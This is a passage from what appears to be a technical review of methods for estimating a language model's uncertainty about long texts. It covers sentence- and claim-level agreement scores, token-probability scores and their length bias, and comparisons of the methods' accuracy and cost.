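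Neither count distinguishes samples that select different facts from samples that contradict each other. "Born in 1976" and "born in 1977" conflict, while "played Thurgood Marshall" and "graduated from Howard University" can both be true, but each pair counts as two distinct claims. The counts therefore measure how much the samples vary, but not how much of that variation comes from harmless differences in selection.

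### Errors grow more frequent and claims depend on one another

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, used human labels for the claims in 183 ChatGPT biographies. They divided each biography into fifths and found that the share of unsupported claims rose towards the end. An automatic checker showed a similar pattern in several later models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which were most factual at the beginning.

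The pattern was weaker for two models from Mistral AI. Their share of supported claims changed little with position, although the number of unsupported claims still rose. Giving models retrieved documents improved factuality overall but did not remove the decline.

Tu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to judge its own claims, rewritten as questions with answers. When they added "None of the above" as an option, the model stopped approving many supported claims, and did so more often for claims from later in the text. They take this as a sign that the model is less confident about later material even when it is right.

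In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three of the possible reasons for the decline on GPT-4o. They first confirmed that longer biographies are less accurate. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% when they asked for 100 words to 90.5% when they asked for 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

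One possible reason is that early errors cause later ones. After an unsupported fact, the next fact was slightly more likely to be unsupported too (a correlation of about 0.1), but facts further apart showed no significant link. Zhao and colleagues also put errors into the first sentence and let the model continue. This lowered the first sentence's accuracy from 97% to 83%, but the accuracy of the rest of the text stayed at about 91%.

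Another possible reason is the length of the preceding text. One experiment tested this by requesting a 200-word section on a person's career after a section of varying length on another topic. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate whether the earlier section had 100 words or more than 400.

The third explanation is that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, keeping the overall mix of topics the same. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics. They conclude that running out of facts is the main cause.

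Their test of early errors may understate how much claims depend on one another. Their example changes Harrison Ford's birth date in the first sentence from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, but little else in a biography depends on the exact date. By contrast, the Haagensen sample that begins by describing a Danish actor goes on to give a birthplace in Copenhagen and a role in the Danish series "Borgen". One early error thus produces several disagreements with the other samples, and a score that counts each separately exaggerates the evidence.

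*IUQ* (2026) includes this dependence in its uncertainty score by passing uncertainty from earlier claims to later ones. It compared several ways of weighting the earlier claims with a baseline that passes on no uncertainty. Exponentially decaying weights worked best, which fits the short-range correlation that Zhao and colleagues measured.

Summaries of long documents show a similar pattern, which *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studies. The explanation may be different for summaries, because the model can take the facts from the source instead of relying on its memory.

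### The sentence-level remedy

The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, called LUQ for "long-text uncertainty quantification", compares sentences with samples instead of comparing whole texts. An entailment model takes another sample r′ as the premise and a sentence s as the hypothesis. The support for the sentence is

support(s, r′) = p(entailment) ÷ (p(entailment) + p(contradiction))

The confidence C(x, rᵢ) in a response rᵢ is the average support for its sentences across all the other samples. The uncertainty of the prompt averages the shortfall over all m responses:

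U(x) = (1/m) × Σ (1 − C(x, rᵢ))

Suppose a biography has five sentences, and another sample supports four of them with a score of 0.95 each but contradicts the fifth, which scores 0.05. The average is 0.77, so the single conflict lowers the similarity moderately. Grouping by mutual entailment would instead treat the two texts as different.

The formula leaves out the neutral label, on the grounds that neutral sentences generally do not affect the factuality of a response. This makes it unreliable when a sample omits a fact. With probabilities of 0.08 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, the support is 0.80. Swapping the entailment and contradiction probabilities lowers the support to 0.20, although the probability of neutral is still 0.90.

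Zhang and colleagues measured factuality automatically with FActScore. As a check, three people rated 50 of the biographies, and their ratings correlated at 0.88 with the automatic ones. The table shows how each uncertainty score correlates with factuality across all the biographies. A good uncertainty score should have a correlation close to −1.

| Model | Average factuality | LUQ | Lexical similarity | Eigenvalue sum | Number of groups |
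|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 56% | −0.74 | −0.70 | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47% | −0.78 | −0.56 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | −0.85 | −0.67 | −0.73 | −0.53 |
| Vicuna-33B | 43% | −0.72 | −0.38 | −0.61 | −0.20 |

Semantic entropy needs token probabilities, so it could be computed for only three of the models, where its correlations ranged from −0.51 to −0.59. SelfCheckNLI, an earlier method that also works sentence by sentence but looks for contradictions, came closest to LUQ. Its correlations ranged from −0.53 to −0.85, and its rank correlation was slightly stronger than LUQ's on Gemini 1.0 Pro and Tulu-2-70B. Much of the gain over the older measures therefore seems to come from working with sentences, and less from the particular formula.

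LUQ also did well on descriptions of diseases, with correlations of −0.67 for GPT-3.5 and about −0.70 for Yi-34B-Chat. Withholding the 15% of GPT-3.5's biographies with the highest uncertainty raised average factuality from 68% to 75%.

The correlation was weakest for GPT-4, partly because its biographies varied less in accuracy and uncertainty. GPT-4 declined to write 13% of the biographies, including about 30% of those for the most obscure people, and the correlations cover only the ones it wrote. Most of these were accurate and had low uncertainty. A narrow range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same. For instance, halving the spread of the uncertainty scores would weaken a correlation of −0.80 to about −0.55.

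The problem may therefore be common among more accurate models. In the later comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, the corresponding correlation for a claim-level score was also weakest for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models.

### Whole-text measures since LUQ

All six models in the LUQ study date from 2023 or early 2024. The study's conclusion that older methods are ineffective on long text was too broad even for its own data, because lexical similarity came within 0.04 of LUQ on GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues computed lexical similarity with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. It is a whole-text measure, but unlike mutual entailment, it gives credit for partial overlap.

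BERTScore has remained competitive on long text. In the biography test by Bouchard and colleagues, its correlations with factuality ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for an entailment score computed claim by claim and 0.31 to 0.47 for semantic entropy. The correlations are positive because the scores measure confidence. Even simple word overlap can be useful. On two sets of summaries, Nguyen and colleagues found that lexical similarity ranked second to their own measure among methods that need no token probabilities, although it had done poorly on short questions.

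Bhardwaj and colleagues report the strongest result for a whole-text measure. They compute an embedding for each of N samples and put the cosines of all pairs into a matrix K. After dividing K by N, so that its eigenvalues λₖ sum to 1, they calculate

I = −(1 ÷ ln N) × Σ λₖ ln λₖ

The score, called semantic isotropy, is 0 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are all at right angles to one another. For ten samples, it is 0.22 if every pair has a cosine of 0.9 and 0.38 if every pair has a cosine of 0.8. The score can therefore help identify less reliable answers even when long texts are all very similar, as long as samples of those answers are somewhat further apart.

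They tested the score on answers of about 500 words about people, books and subjects from trivia questions. With every embedding model they tried, it predicted factuality better than all the other methods they compared, including a version of LUQ that works with single claims. Processing 20 answers took 1.8 seconds, compared with about five minutes for the claim-level LUQ. With most embedding models, its performance was roughly stable for answers of 125 to 1,000 words.

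Cosine similarity did less well in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, where its correlations with factuality were between 0.37 and 0.56. The two studies used different models, embeddings and prediction targets. Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted the average factuality of all the samples for a prompt, which suits a prompt-level score, while Bouchard and colleagues predicted the factuality of one particular response.

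Like other agreement measures, the embedding score misses errors that a model repeats in every sample. It was also less informative for GPT-4.1 Mini on the trivia subjects, where the answers had a uniform style even when they were wrong.

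## Token probabilities and the length of the output

Agreement measures need several samples per prompt. An older family of scores can work from a single output, using the probability the model assigned to each token. Anyone running an open model can read these probabilities, but *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that only some vendors, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, provide them through their APIs.

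Write pₜ for the probability of token t given everything before it, L for the number of tokens in the output, and Hₜ for the entropy of the model's distribution over its whole vocabulary at step t. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, define the main scores as follows:

| Score | Formula | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −ln p(y \| x) = −Σ ln pₜ | One output |
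| Perplexity | −(1/L) Σ ln pₜ | One output |
| Mean token entropy | (1/L) Σ Hₜ | One output |
| Sampled sequence entropy | the average of −ln p(y \| x) over several samples | The prompt |
| Normalised sampled entropy | the same average, after dividing each sample's value by its length | The prompt |

Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of the average in the table, but this makes no difference to the ranking of outputs.

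In the ferry summary, the options after "by" were "bus" (0.80), "free" (0.15) and "coach" (0.05). Writing "free" adds −ln 0.15 = 1.90 to the sequence score, while "bus" would have added 0.22. The entropy at this step is 0.61 whichever word is chosen, because it is calculated from all three probabilities. Mean token entropy therefore reflects the spread of probability across the options at this step, but not which option the model chose.

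### Why longer outputs look less certain

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and a text of 150 tokens has a probability of about 1.4 in ten million. Their negative log probabilities are 1.05 and 15.8, even though the probability per token is the same. Adding a correct sentence to a summary therefore makes it look more uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, longer samples contribute more to sampled entropy.

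The usual remedy is to divide by length, and *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* does this for all its measures so that outputs of different lengths can be compared. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. That is sometimes roughly right, but not when longer outputs are wrong more often. Ielanskyi and colleagues call the division an ad hoc solution, and *MARS* (2024) adds that the normalised values no longer form a probability distribution.

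Averaging also hides isolated low-probability tokens. The table compares texts in which every token has a probability of 0.95 with texts in which one token has a probability of 0.1 instead.

| | 10 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all tokens at 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Average, one token at 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.066 |
| Sum, all tokens at 0.95 | 0.51 | 7.7 |
| Sum, one token at 0.1 | 2.8 | 9.9 |

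In the short text, the weak token makes the average more than five times as large. In the long text, it raises the average by only 0.015. A text with no weak token would have a higher average, 0.073, if each of its tokens had a probability of 0.93. The sum isn't much better for detecting the weak token, which adds 2.25 to it, about as much as 44 more tokens with a probability of 0.95 would.

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) reports both problems in systems where a small model answers first and passes an input to a larger model if its confidence score is low. When the score was the sum of the token log-probabilities, the small model tended to pass on inputs with long outputs, regardless of the outputs' quality. When the score was the average, it could pass on too many inputs with short outputs.

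The average can overcorrect because later tokens are usually easier for models to predict. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that average log-probability rises steadily over the course of a response. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) measured a rise of about 0.15 for every 10 tokens after the twentieth. Longer texts contain more of these easy tokens, so their averages are higher. But predictable wording can still be factually wrong, and in the biographies that Tu and colleagues studied, the share of unsupported claims rose towards the end.

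### Scores based on the weakest tokens

An alternative is the minimum token probability, which scores a text by its least probable token alone. In the example above, this score is 0.1 for both the short and the long text with the weak token. Gupta and colleagues generalised the idea to quantiles, such as the probability below which a tenth of the tokens fall. Quantiles could do better than sums and averages, but no single quantile worked well on every task. They got the most consistent results from a rule trained on many quantiles at once.

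A low probability does not always signal doubt about a fact. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examined the least probable tokens in models' written reasoning. Some were words that express confusion, but others were interchangeable openings such as "Okay" and "Alright". Even so, the lowest 5–15% of tokens separated correct from incorrect reasoning best. TokenSAR, which Ielanskyi and colleagues describe, is meant to discount harmless words. It removes each token in turn, measures how much the meaning changes, and gives more weight in the average to tokens whose removal changes the meaning more.

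The minimum token probability also depends on length. Suppose each token has a 2% chance of being a harmless word with a probability below 0.1. A 10-token text then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such word, and a 150-token text has a 95% chance.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found a similar effect in a score that takes the lowest average confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. A small reasoning model made 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems from two collections. The score picked out correct attempts with an AUROC of 0.585 on one collection and 0.625 on the other, while preferring shorter attempts gave 0.715 and 0.636. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than guessing. A longer text has more chances to include a stretch of low confidence, whether or not its answer is correct.

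### Correcting the score for length

Vashurin and colleagues leave the original score as it is and remove its length trend afterwards. Their method, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, takes a set of outputs and fits a straight line that predicts the score u from the length L:

û = αL + β

The corrected score is the residual, u − û, which shows how uncertain an output is compared with what is normal for its length. This is enough if quality does not depend on length. If it does, the method uses labelled examples to fit a second line for quality, q̂ = δL + γ, and restores that part of the trend:

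corrected score = u − û − q̂

Suppose perplexity follows û = 0.60 − 0.004L and quality follows q̂ = 0.50 + 0.001L. Summary A has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 0.50, and summary B has 50 tokens and a perplexity of 0.44.

| | A (20 tokens) | B (50 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Expected for its length | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Residual | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Expected quality | 0.52 | 0.55 |
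| Corrected score | −0.54 | −0.51 |

A is more uncertain by the original score, but B has high perplexity for its length. Restoring the quality trend halves the gap between A and B, since longer summaries tend to be better in this example. The formula subtracts quality directly from uncertainty, so the result depends on the scales of both.

Vashurin and colleagues tested the correction on eight translation datasets, on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and on XSum (one-sentence summaries of BBC articles). They used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on all three tasks, and EuroLLM on translation only. The table gives the average gain in PRR. The ranges for translation cover three automatic measures of translation quality.

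| Score | Translation | Arithmetic | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Perplexity | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Sampled sequence entropy | 0.07 to 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Normalised sampled entropy | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The correction helps most when a score changes with output length but quality does not. In translation, the uncertainty given by sequence probability was much higher for longer outputs, although their measured quality was nearly the same. In one extreme case, Llama's translations from Finnish, the correction raised the PRR of sequence probability from 0.19 to 0.47. In arithmetic, longer solutions were wrong more often, so sequence probability already changed with length in the right direction, and the correction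 did not improve it. Perplexity wrongly fell with length, and the correction raised its PRR by 0.09.

Translation quality is only approximately independent of length. Quality had a statistically significant trend with length in 45 of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and quality measure, though most of the trends were small. The quality measures may also be biased by length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that programs that estimate translation quality systematically underrate longer translations.

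On XSum, perplexity fell with length more steeply than in translation. Longer summaries also had somewhat higher AlignScores, the automatic faithfulness measure that served as the label, so part of the fall was justified. The correction changed little:

| Scores on XSum | PRR before | PRR after |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Both sampled entropies, lexical similarity | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

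Most of the error in these scores on one-sentence summaries must come from something other than length bias, because removing that bias did not bring the PRR much closer to 1. The correction could matter more for summaries of several paragraphs, which vary more in length.

The scores that need several samples did far worse on XSum than the scores computed from a single output, although they reached 0.34 to 0.39 on arithmetic. A likely reason is that an article can have many good summaries, while an arithmetic problem has one correct answer.

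Estimating the quality trend also requires labelled examples from the intended task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used output length to predict correctness in eight models. When a predictor fitted on one benchmark was applied to another, its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220, more than for any other signal in the study.

Researchers can also control for length by comparing only outputs of similar length, instead of fitting a line. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, sorted the answers of three recent reasoning models into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group. The AUROC of length alone fell from 0.686 to 0.524, which is close to guessing. The AUROC of perplexity fell by only 0.016 from 0.669, so most of its signal on these tasks did not come from length. The tasks were questions and mathematics problems,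 not summaries.

### When the label depends on length too

Length can also bias the correctness label. For example, if the reference answer to a question about the capital of Australia is "Canberra", the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is right, but only one of its six words matches the reference. Its ROUGE-L score is 0.29, and many studies count anything below 0.3 or 0.5 as wrong. The six-word answer also tends to have a lower sequence probability, so the evaluation can count that low probability as a correctly detected error even though the answer is right.

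The effect can be large. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are short and 50 are long, and that 10 in each group are wrong. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling program also marks half of the correct long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC of length rises to 0.71.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* proves that any bias shared by the uncertainty score and the correctness label systematically distorts the AUROC, and shows that this happens in practice. The experiments combined eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling correctness, on four sets of questions and four models. Scores from several of the methods correlated with answer length, as did labels based on ROUGE-L, which favoured short answers.

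Two baselines that used only the length of the answer were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but finished last when a language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that people had rated, the language-model judges and AlignScore agreed best with the human ratings. The study therefore recommends using a language-model judge where possible, after checking it against human labels for the same task.

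*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's answers to Google search questions fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 when GPT-4o mini judged the answers. For Llama's answers to the same questions, it fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, so how much ROUGE-L distorts the score depends on the model. The paper also found that the average and spread of answer lengths could rival semantic entropy as a detector, which suggests that length sometimes carries real information.

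All this evidence comes from short answers, but the same risk applies to summaries when the label is word overlap with a reference summary. On Llama 2's email summaries, He and colleagues found that sequence probability seemed useful under ROUGE-L but worse than random under an entailment-based measure. A length bias shared by sequence probability and ROUGE-L might help explain the difference, but their comparison does not isolate the cause.

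### Copying and rewriting in early summarisers

Token probabilities in a summary also depend on how closely it follows the wording of the source. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) studied this with PEGASUS and BART, two leading summarisers of the time. They measured the entropy of the next token at 10,000 steps for each combination of model and dataset, and checked whether each pair of neighbouring words in the summary also appeared in the source.

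| Dataset | Median entropy, word pair in the source | Median entropy, new word pair |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (mostly extractive summaries) | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| XSum (mostly abstractive summaries) | 1.20 | 1.75 |

Entropy was highest at the beginning of a sentence. On CNN/Daily Mail, it then dropped quickly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models first chose a source sentence and then copied it with little uncertainty. On XSum, entropy stayed high until about 80% of the sentence was complete. Short factual phrases that the models probably copied had very low entropy. For example, the three words in "16 felony counts" had entropies of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.01.

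A faithful paraphrase can look more uncertain than a copied sentence because it can be worded in more ways. Copied text is also usually faithful, so a token-probability score could be related to faithfulness without detecting any errors. This may account for part of the PRR of about 0.35 on XSum, but Vashurin and colleagues did not separate copied from rewritten text, and Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were faithful.

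## Scoring a long text claim by claim

A single score for a whole text, whether it comes from repeated samples or token probabilities, can't show a reader which statement to doubt. Claim-level methods score each statement separately. Bouchard and colleagues describe them as variations on a three-step procedure. A program first splits the text into sentences or claims. It then gives each one a confidence score from 0 to 1, usually by comparing it with other outputs of the same model. Finally, it combines the scores, most simply by averaging them, to rate the whole text.

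### Splitting the text

Ordinary software can split a text into sentences, but extracting claims takes a language model. Bouchard and colleagues told theirs to write claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. One of their examples turns a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three overlap, because they describe Collins as Command Module Pilot, as Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and as Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the sentence had his post wrong, that one mistake would produce three wrong claims.

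The extraction seems reliable. Two members of the team checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. They found one claim that misrepresented the answer, 13 that made no sense out of context, and three facts that the model had left out.

Scoring sentences is a different task from scoring claims, because a sentence in these answers contained about five claims on average, and one wrong claim normally makes the whole sentence wrong. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. If errors were independent across claims, only about 20% of five-claim sentences would be free of them, so errors seem to cluster in the same sentences. When a sentence gets a low score, the reader also has to work out which claim is wrong.

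### Four ways to score a claim

The ferry summary can show how the methods differ. It reads, "A cracked hull has halted the Selby Point ferry, probably for three weeks, and passengers will go round the estuary by free bus." Suppose the model writes four more summaries of the same news item:

1. The Selby Point ferry has a cracked hull and will not run for three weeks. Passengers will go by bus.
2. The Selby Point ferry has stopped because of a cracked hull. Passengers will go by bus, which is free.
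3. With a crack in its hull, the Selby Point ferry will not run for three weeks. Passengers will go by bus.
4. The Selby Point ferry will not run for three weeks. Passengers will go by bus and must pay a fare.

The simplest approach is to check the claim against each whole sample. With m samples, the claim's support is

support(claim) = (1/m) × Σⱼ p(sample j entails the claim)

Only sample 2 entails "the bus is free", so a perfect entailment model gives this claim a support of 0.25. All four samples entail "passengers will go by bus", so its support is 1. The idea comes from SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023 to find hallucinations by comparing parts of a text with further samples from the same model. LUQ is a sentence-level version that leaves out the neutral label.

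A program can also count the samples that do not contradict the claim. Samples 1 and 3 don't mention a fare, so only sample 4 contradicts the claim that the bus is free, and the confidence score rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

Matching splits the samples as well, and compares the claim with the closest unit in each one:

confidence(claim) = (1/m) × Σⱼ (highest similarity between the claim and any unit of sample j)

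One of the two versions of LUQ works this way with sentences. Suppose the two sentences of sample 2 entail "the bus is free" with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.96. The program keeps the higher value, 0.96. If the highest values for the other samples are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.02, the confidence is the average of all four, 0.30.

Matching fails if similarity is measured as the absence of contradiction. The second sentence of sample 4 contradicts the claim that the bus is free, but the first sentence, about the ferry, does not. The program keeps the higher value, which comes from the ferry sentence, so the contradiction doesn't affect the score. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, this version had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.60 on biographies and at most 0.50 on questions about science and geography.

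The long-text version of semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 together with the short-answer version, takes a different route. A language model turns each claim into a question that the claim would answer. The model under test answers the question several times, and a program measures how far these short answers agree. Bouchard and colleagues generalise this to any measure of agreement between the first answer a₀ and m others:

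confidence(claim) = (1/m) × Σⱼ agreement(a₀, aⱼ)

For "the bus is free", the question could be "How much does the bus cost?" Suppose the model first answers "It is free". Of five more answers, two are the same, two give a fare of two pounds, and one is that the article does not mention a fare. The agreement is 2/5, or 0.40, and the semantic entropy of all six answers is 1.01 nats. For a summary, the prompt would have to include the article, because the model can't get the fare or its absence from memory.

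Graph methods use the links between all claims and all samples. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. A program extracts the claims from every sample, merges duplicates and connects a claim to a sample if the sample entails it. Claims near the centre of the graph get high confidence.

Their most successful measure was closeness centrality, which uses the number of steps from a claim to every other node. With m samples and n distinct claims,

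closeness(claim) = (m + 2(n − 1)) ÷ (sum of distances from the claim to all other nodes)

The top line is the smallest possible sum. A claim can be one step from every sample, but it is at least two steps from any other claim because claims connect only through samples. The four samples add one new claim, "passengers must pay for the bus", to the five in the original summary. Each claim therefore has five others, and the sum is at least 4 + 2 × 5 = 14.

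"The bus is free" is one step from sample 2 and three steps from each of the other samples. It is two steps from the three other claims in sample 2 and four steps from the remaining two claims. The distances add up to 24, which gives a closeness of 14/24, or 0.58.

| Claim | Samples that entail it | Support | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry has stopped running | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
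| Passengers will go by bus | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The hull is cracked | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The ferry will be out of service for three weeks | 1, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The bus is free | 2 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Passengers must pay for the bus | 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Here closeness ranks the claims in the same order as support, but it can also separate claims with equal support. If sample 1 added that Coastline runs the ferry, that claim would have a support of 0.25, like the free bus. Its closeness would be 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the free bus in the enlarged network, because sample 1 has more in common with the other samples than the sample that mentions the free bus. Closeness therefore gives a claim a higher score if it appears in a more typical sample.

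### The methods compared on the same answers

Jiang and colleagues found that closeness consistently outperformed the other measures they tested, both on biographies and on long answers about subjects from the PopQA question set. Bouchard and colleagues made a broader comparison with five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and 400 short texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, plus ten further samples for each prompt.

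This experiment used closed-book questions, like the other long-text experiments described here. The evidence for claim-level scores therefore comes mostly from text that models wrote from memory, not from summaries of a document in the prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each unit by comparing it with the Wikipedia article on the subject. A true statement counts as an error if the article does not support it, so the labels measure support by Wikipedia rather than truth. As a check, GPT-4o relabelled a selection of the units. The two models agreed well on claims (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.84) and less well on sentences (0.63 to 0.70).

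The table gives the range of AUROC values across the five models. For methods with several versions, each value comes from the version that did best with that model, which slightly favours methods with many versions.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Claim centrality in a graph | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Questions about claims | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
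| The model's stated confidence in claims | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Sentence support | 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Matched sentences | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Questions about sentences | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.63 |

For each model and question set, the best claim-level AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, while no sentence-level AUROC exceeded 0.72. Noisier sentence labels may explain part of this gap, since label noise moves the measured AUROC towards 0.5. But sentences are also harder to score because, as noted above, a single score covers both the right and wrong claims in a sentence.

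Claim support scored best, or within 0.01 of the best, for every combination of model and question set, so the extra information in the graph added very little. The best graph measure varied, with closeness and PageRank leading most often. Jiang and colleagues, using other models and data, found that closeness was clearly best.

Of the versions of claim support, the probability of entailment did best in all ten combinations, ahead of the absence of contradiction and the LUQ formula. So when a sample doesn't mention a claim, it is better to count the omission against the claim than to ignore it, at least for texts written from memory. This rule could be less useful for summaries, which may leave out a supported fact to save space.

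Claim support needs few samples. Going from one sample to three raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

A score that ranks claims well can still be useless as a probability of being correct. PageRank values sum to 1 over the network, so with dozens of nodes each value is close to zero, whether the claim is right or wrong. PageRank's calibration error was therefore 0.63 to 0.78, close to the share of correct claims. Entailment-based claim support had an error of 0.10 to 0.17.

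### What each method costs

The next table shows roughly how much computation these methods need for a text with five sentences and 25 claims. The extra outputs include the samples and whatever a language model writes when it extracts claims, merges them or writes questions. The last column shows how long Bouchard and colleagues needed to compare texts for one model and one question set on a single, fairly modest graphics processor, excluding the time to generate the outputs.

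| Method | Extra model outputs per prompt | Comparisons per prompt | Time for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence support | 10 | 50 | 0.5 hours |
| Matched sentences | 10 | 250 | 2.5 hours |
| Claim support | 11 | 250 | 2.5 hours |
| Claim centrality in a graph | 31 | 750 | 7.5 hours |
| Questions about claims | 176 | 250 | 2.5 hours |

Graph methods need three times as many comparisons as claim support because the pooled samples contain about three times as many distinct claims as one answer. Question-based scoring also takes a lot of compute, because each claim needs its own question and six answers, even though the answers are short. Matching claims with claims would take 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons per prompt, so Bouchard and colleagues matched only sentences.

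They recommend claim support as the default, and sentence support where extracting claims would take too much compute. Their results back this recommendation, but they used only one entailment model and one sampling temperature, and other choices could change the ranking.

### From claim scores to a score for the text

Averaging the claim scores gives a whole-text score again, but one that has taken each claim into account. Bouchard and colleagues correlated such averages with the share of correct units in each text. The earlier figures for biographies look less settled beside the results for science and geography:

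| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support, averaged | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Closeness, averaged | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Questions about claims (no contradiction), averaged | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sentence support, averaged | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERTScore between whole texts | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| No contradiction between whole texts | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
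| Semantic entropy of whole texts | 0.31 to 0.47 | −0.05 to 0.31 |

On biographies, claim support and closeness usually did slightly better than BERTScore. On science and geography, BERTScore was nearly useless and claim support was weak for most models. Scores based only on contradictions worked best there, including the question-based score that had been poor at finding individual errors.

One possible explanation is that a request for "some facts" about a mountain lets the model choose different facts each time, so a claim's lack of support is weaker evidence of an error. But for four of the five models, the samples on science and geography contained fewer distinct claims, relative to the number of claims per answer, than the biography samples did. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that noise in the claim scores may build up during averaging. Neither explanation has been tested directly.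 In practice, a whole-text score that works well on biographies may fail on other subjects.

Taking the lowest claim score instead of the average reduced the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The five claims of the ferry summary have an average support of 0.75 and a minimum of 0.25. A summary with five claims, each with a support of 0.30, would score higher by the minimum and much lower by the average. The average is the more sensible choice for predicting the share of correct claims.

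The minimum claim score might suit a reader who wants to reject any text with an error. Bouchard and colleagues mention this use for high-risk applications but don't test it, because they compare every score with the text's average correctness. A geometric mean and an average weighted by rank did better than the plain average in about a fifth of cases.

Keeping the claims separate also lets a program remove the doubtful ones. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Out of 100 claims, this would remove about 23 of the 28 wrong ones and about 27 of the 72 right ones.

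### Adapting short-answer methods to claims

Most uncertainty scores for short answers take a question and an answer as input, but a claim in a long text has no question of its own. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* compares three ways to apply these scores to such claims. The table shows each one applied to the claim that George Orwell wrote the novel *1984*, taken from a long reply to "Who is George Orwell?"

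| Approach | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Who is George Orwell? | The claim |
| New question | Who wrote the novel *1984*? | The claim |
| New question and new answer | Who wrote the novel *1984*? | The model's fresh answer, if it has the same meaning as the claim |

If the fresh answer does not match the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty. A program can also write several questions for each claim and combine the scores.

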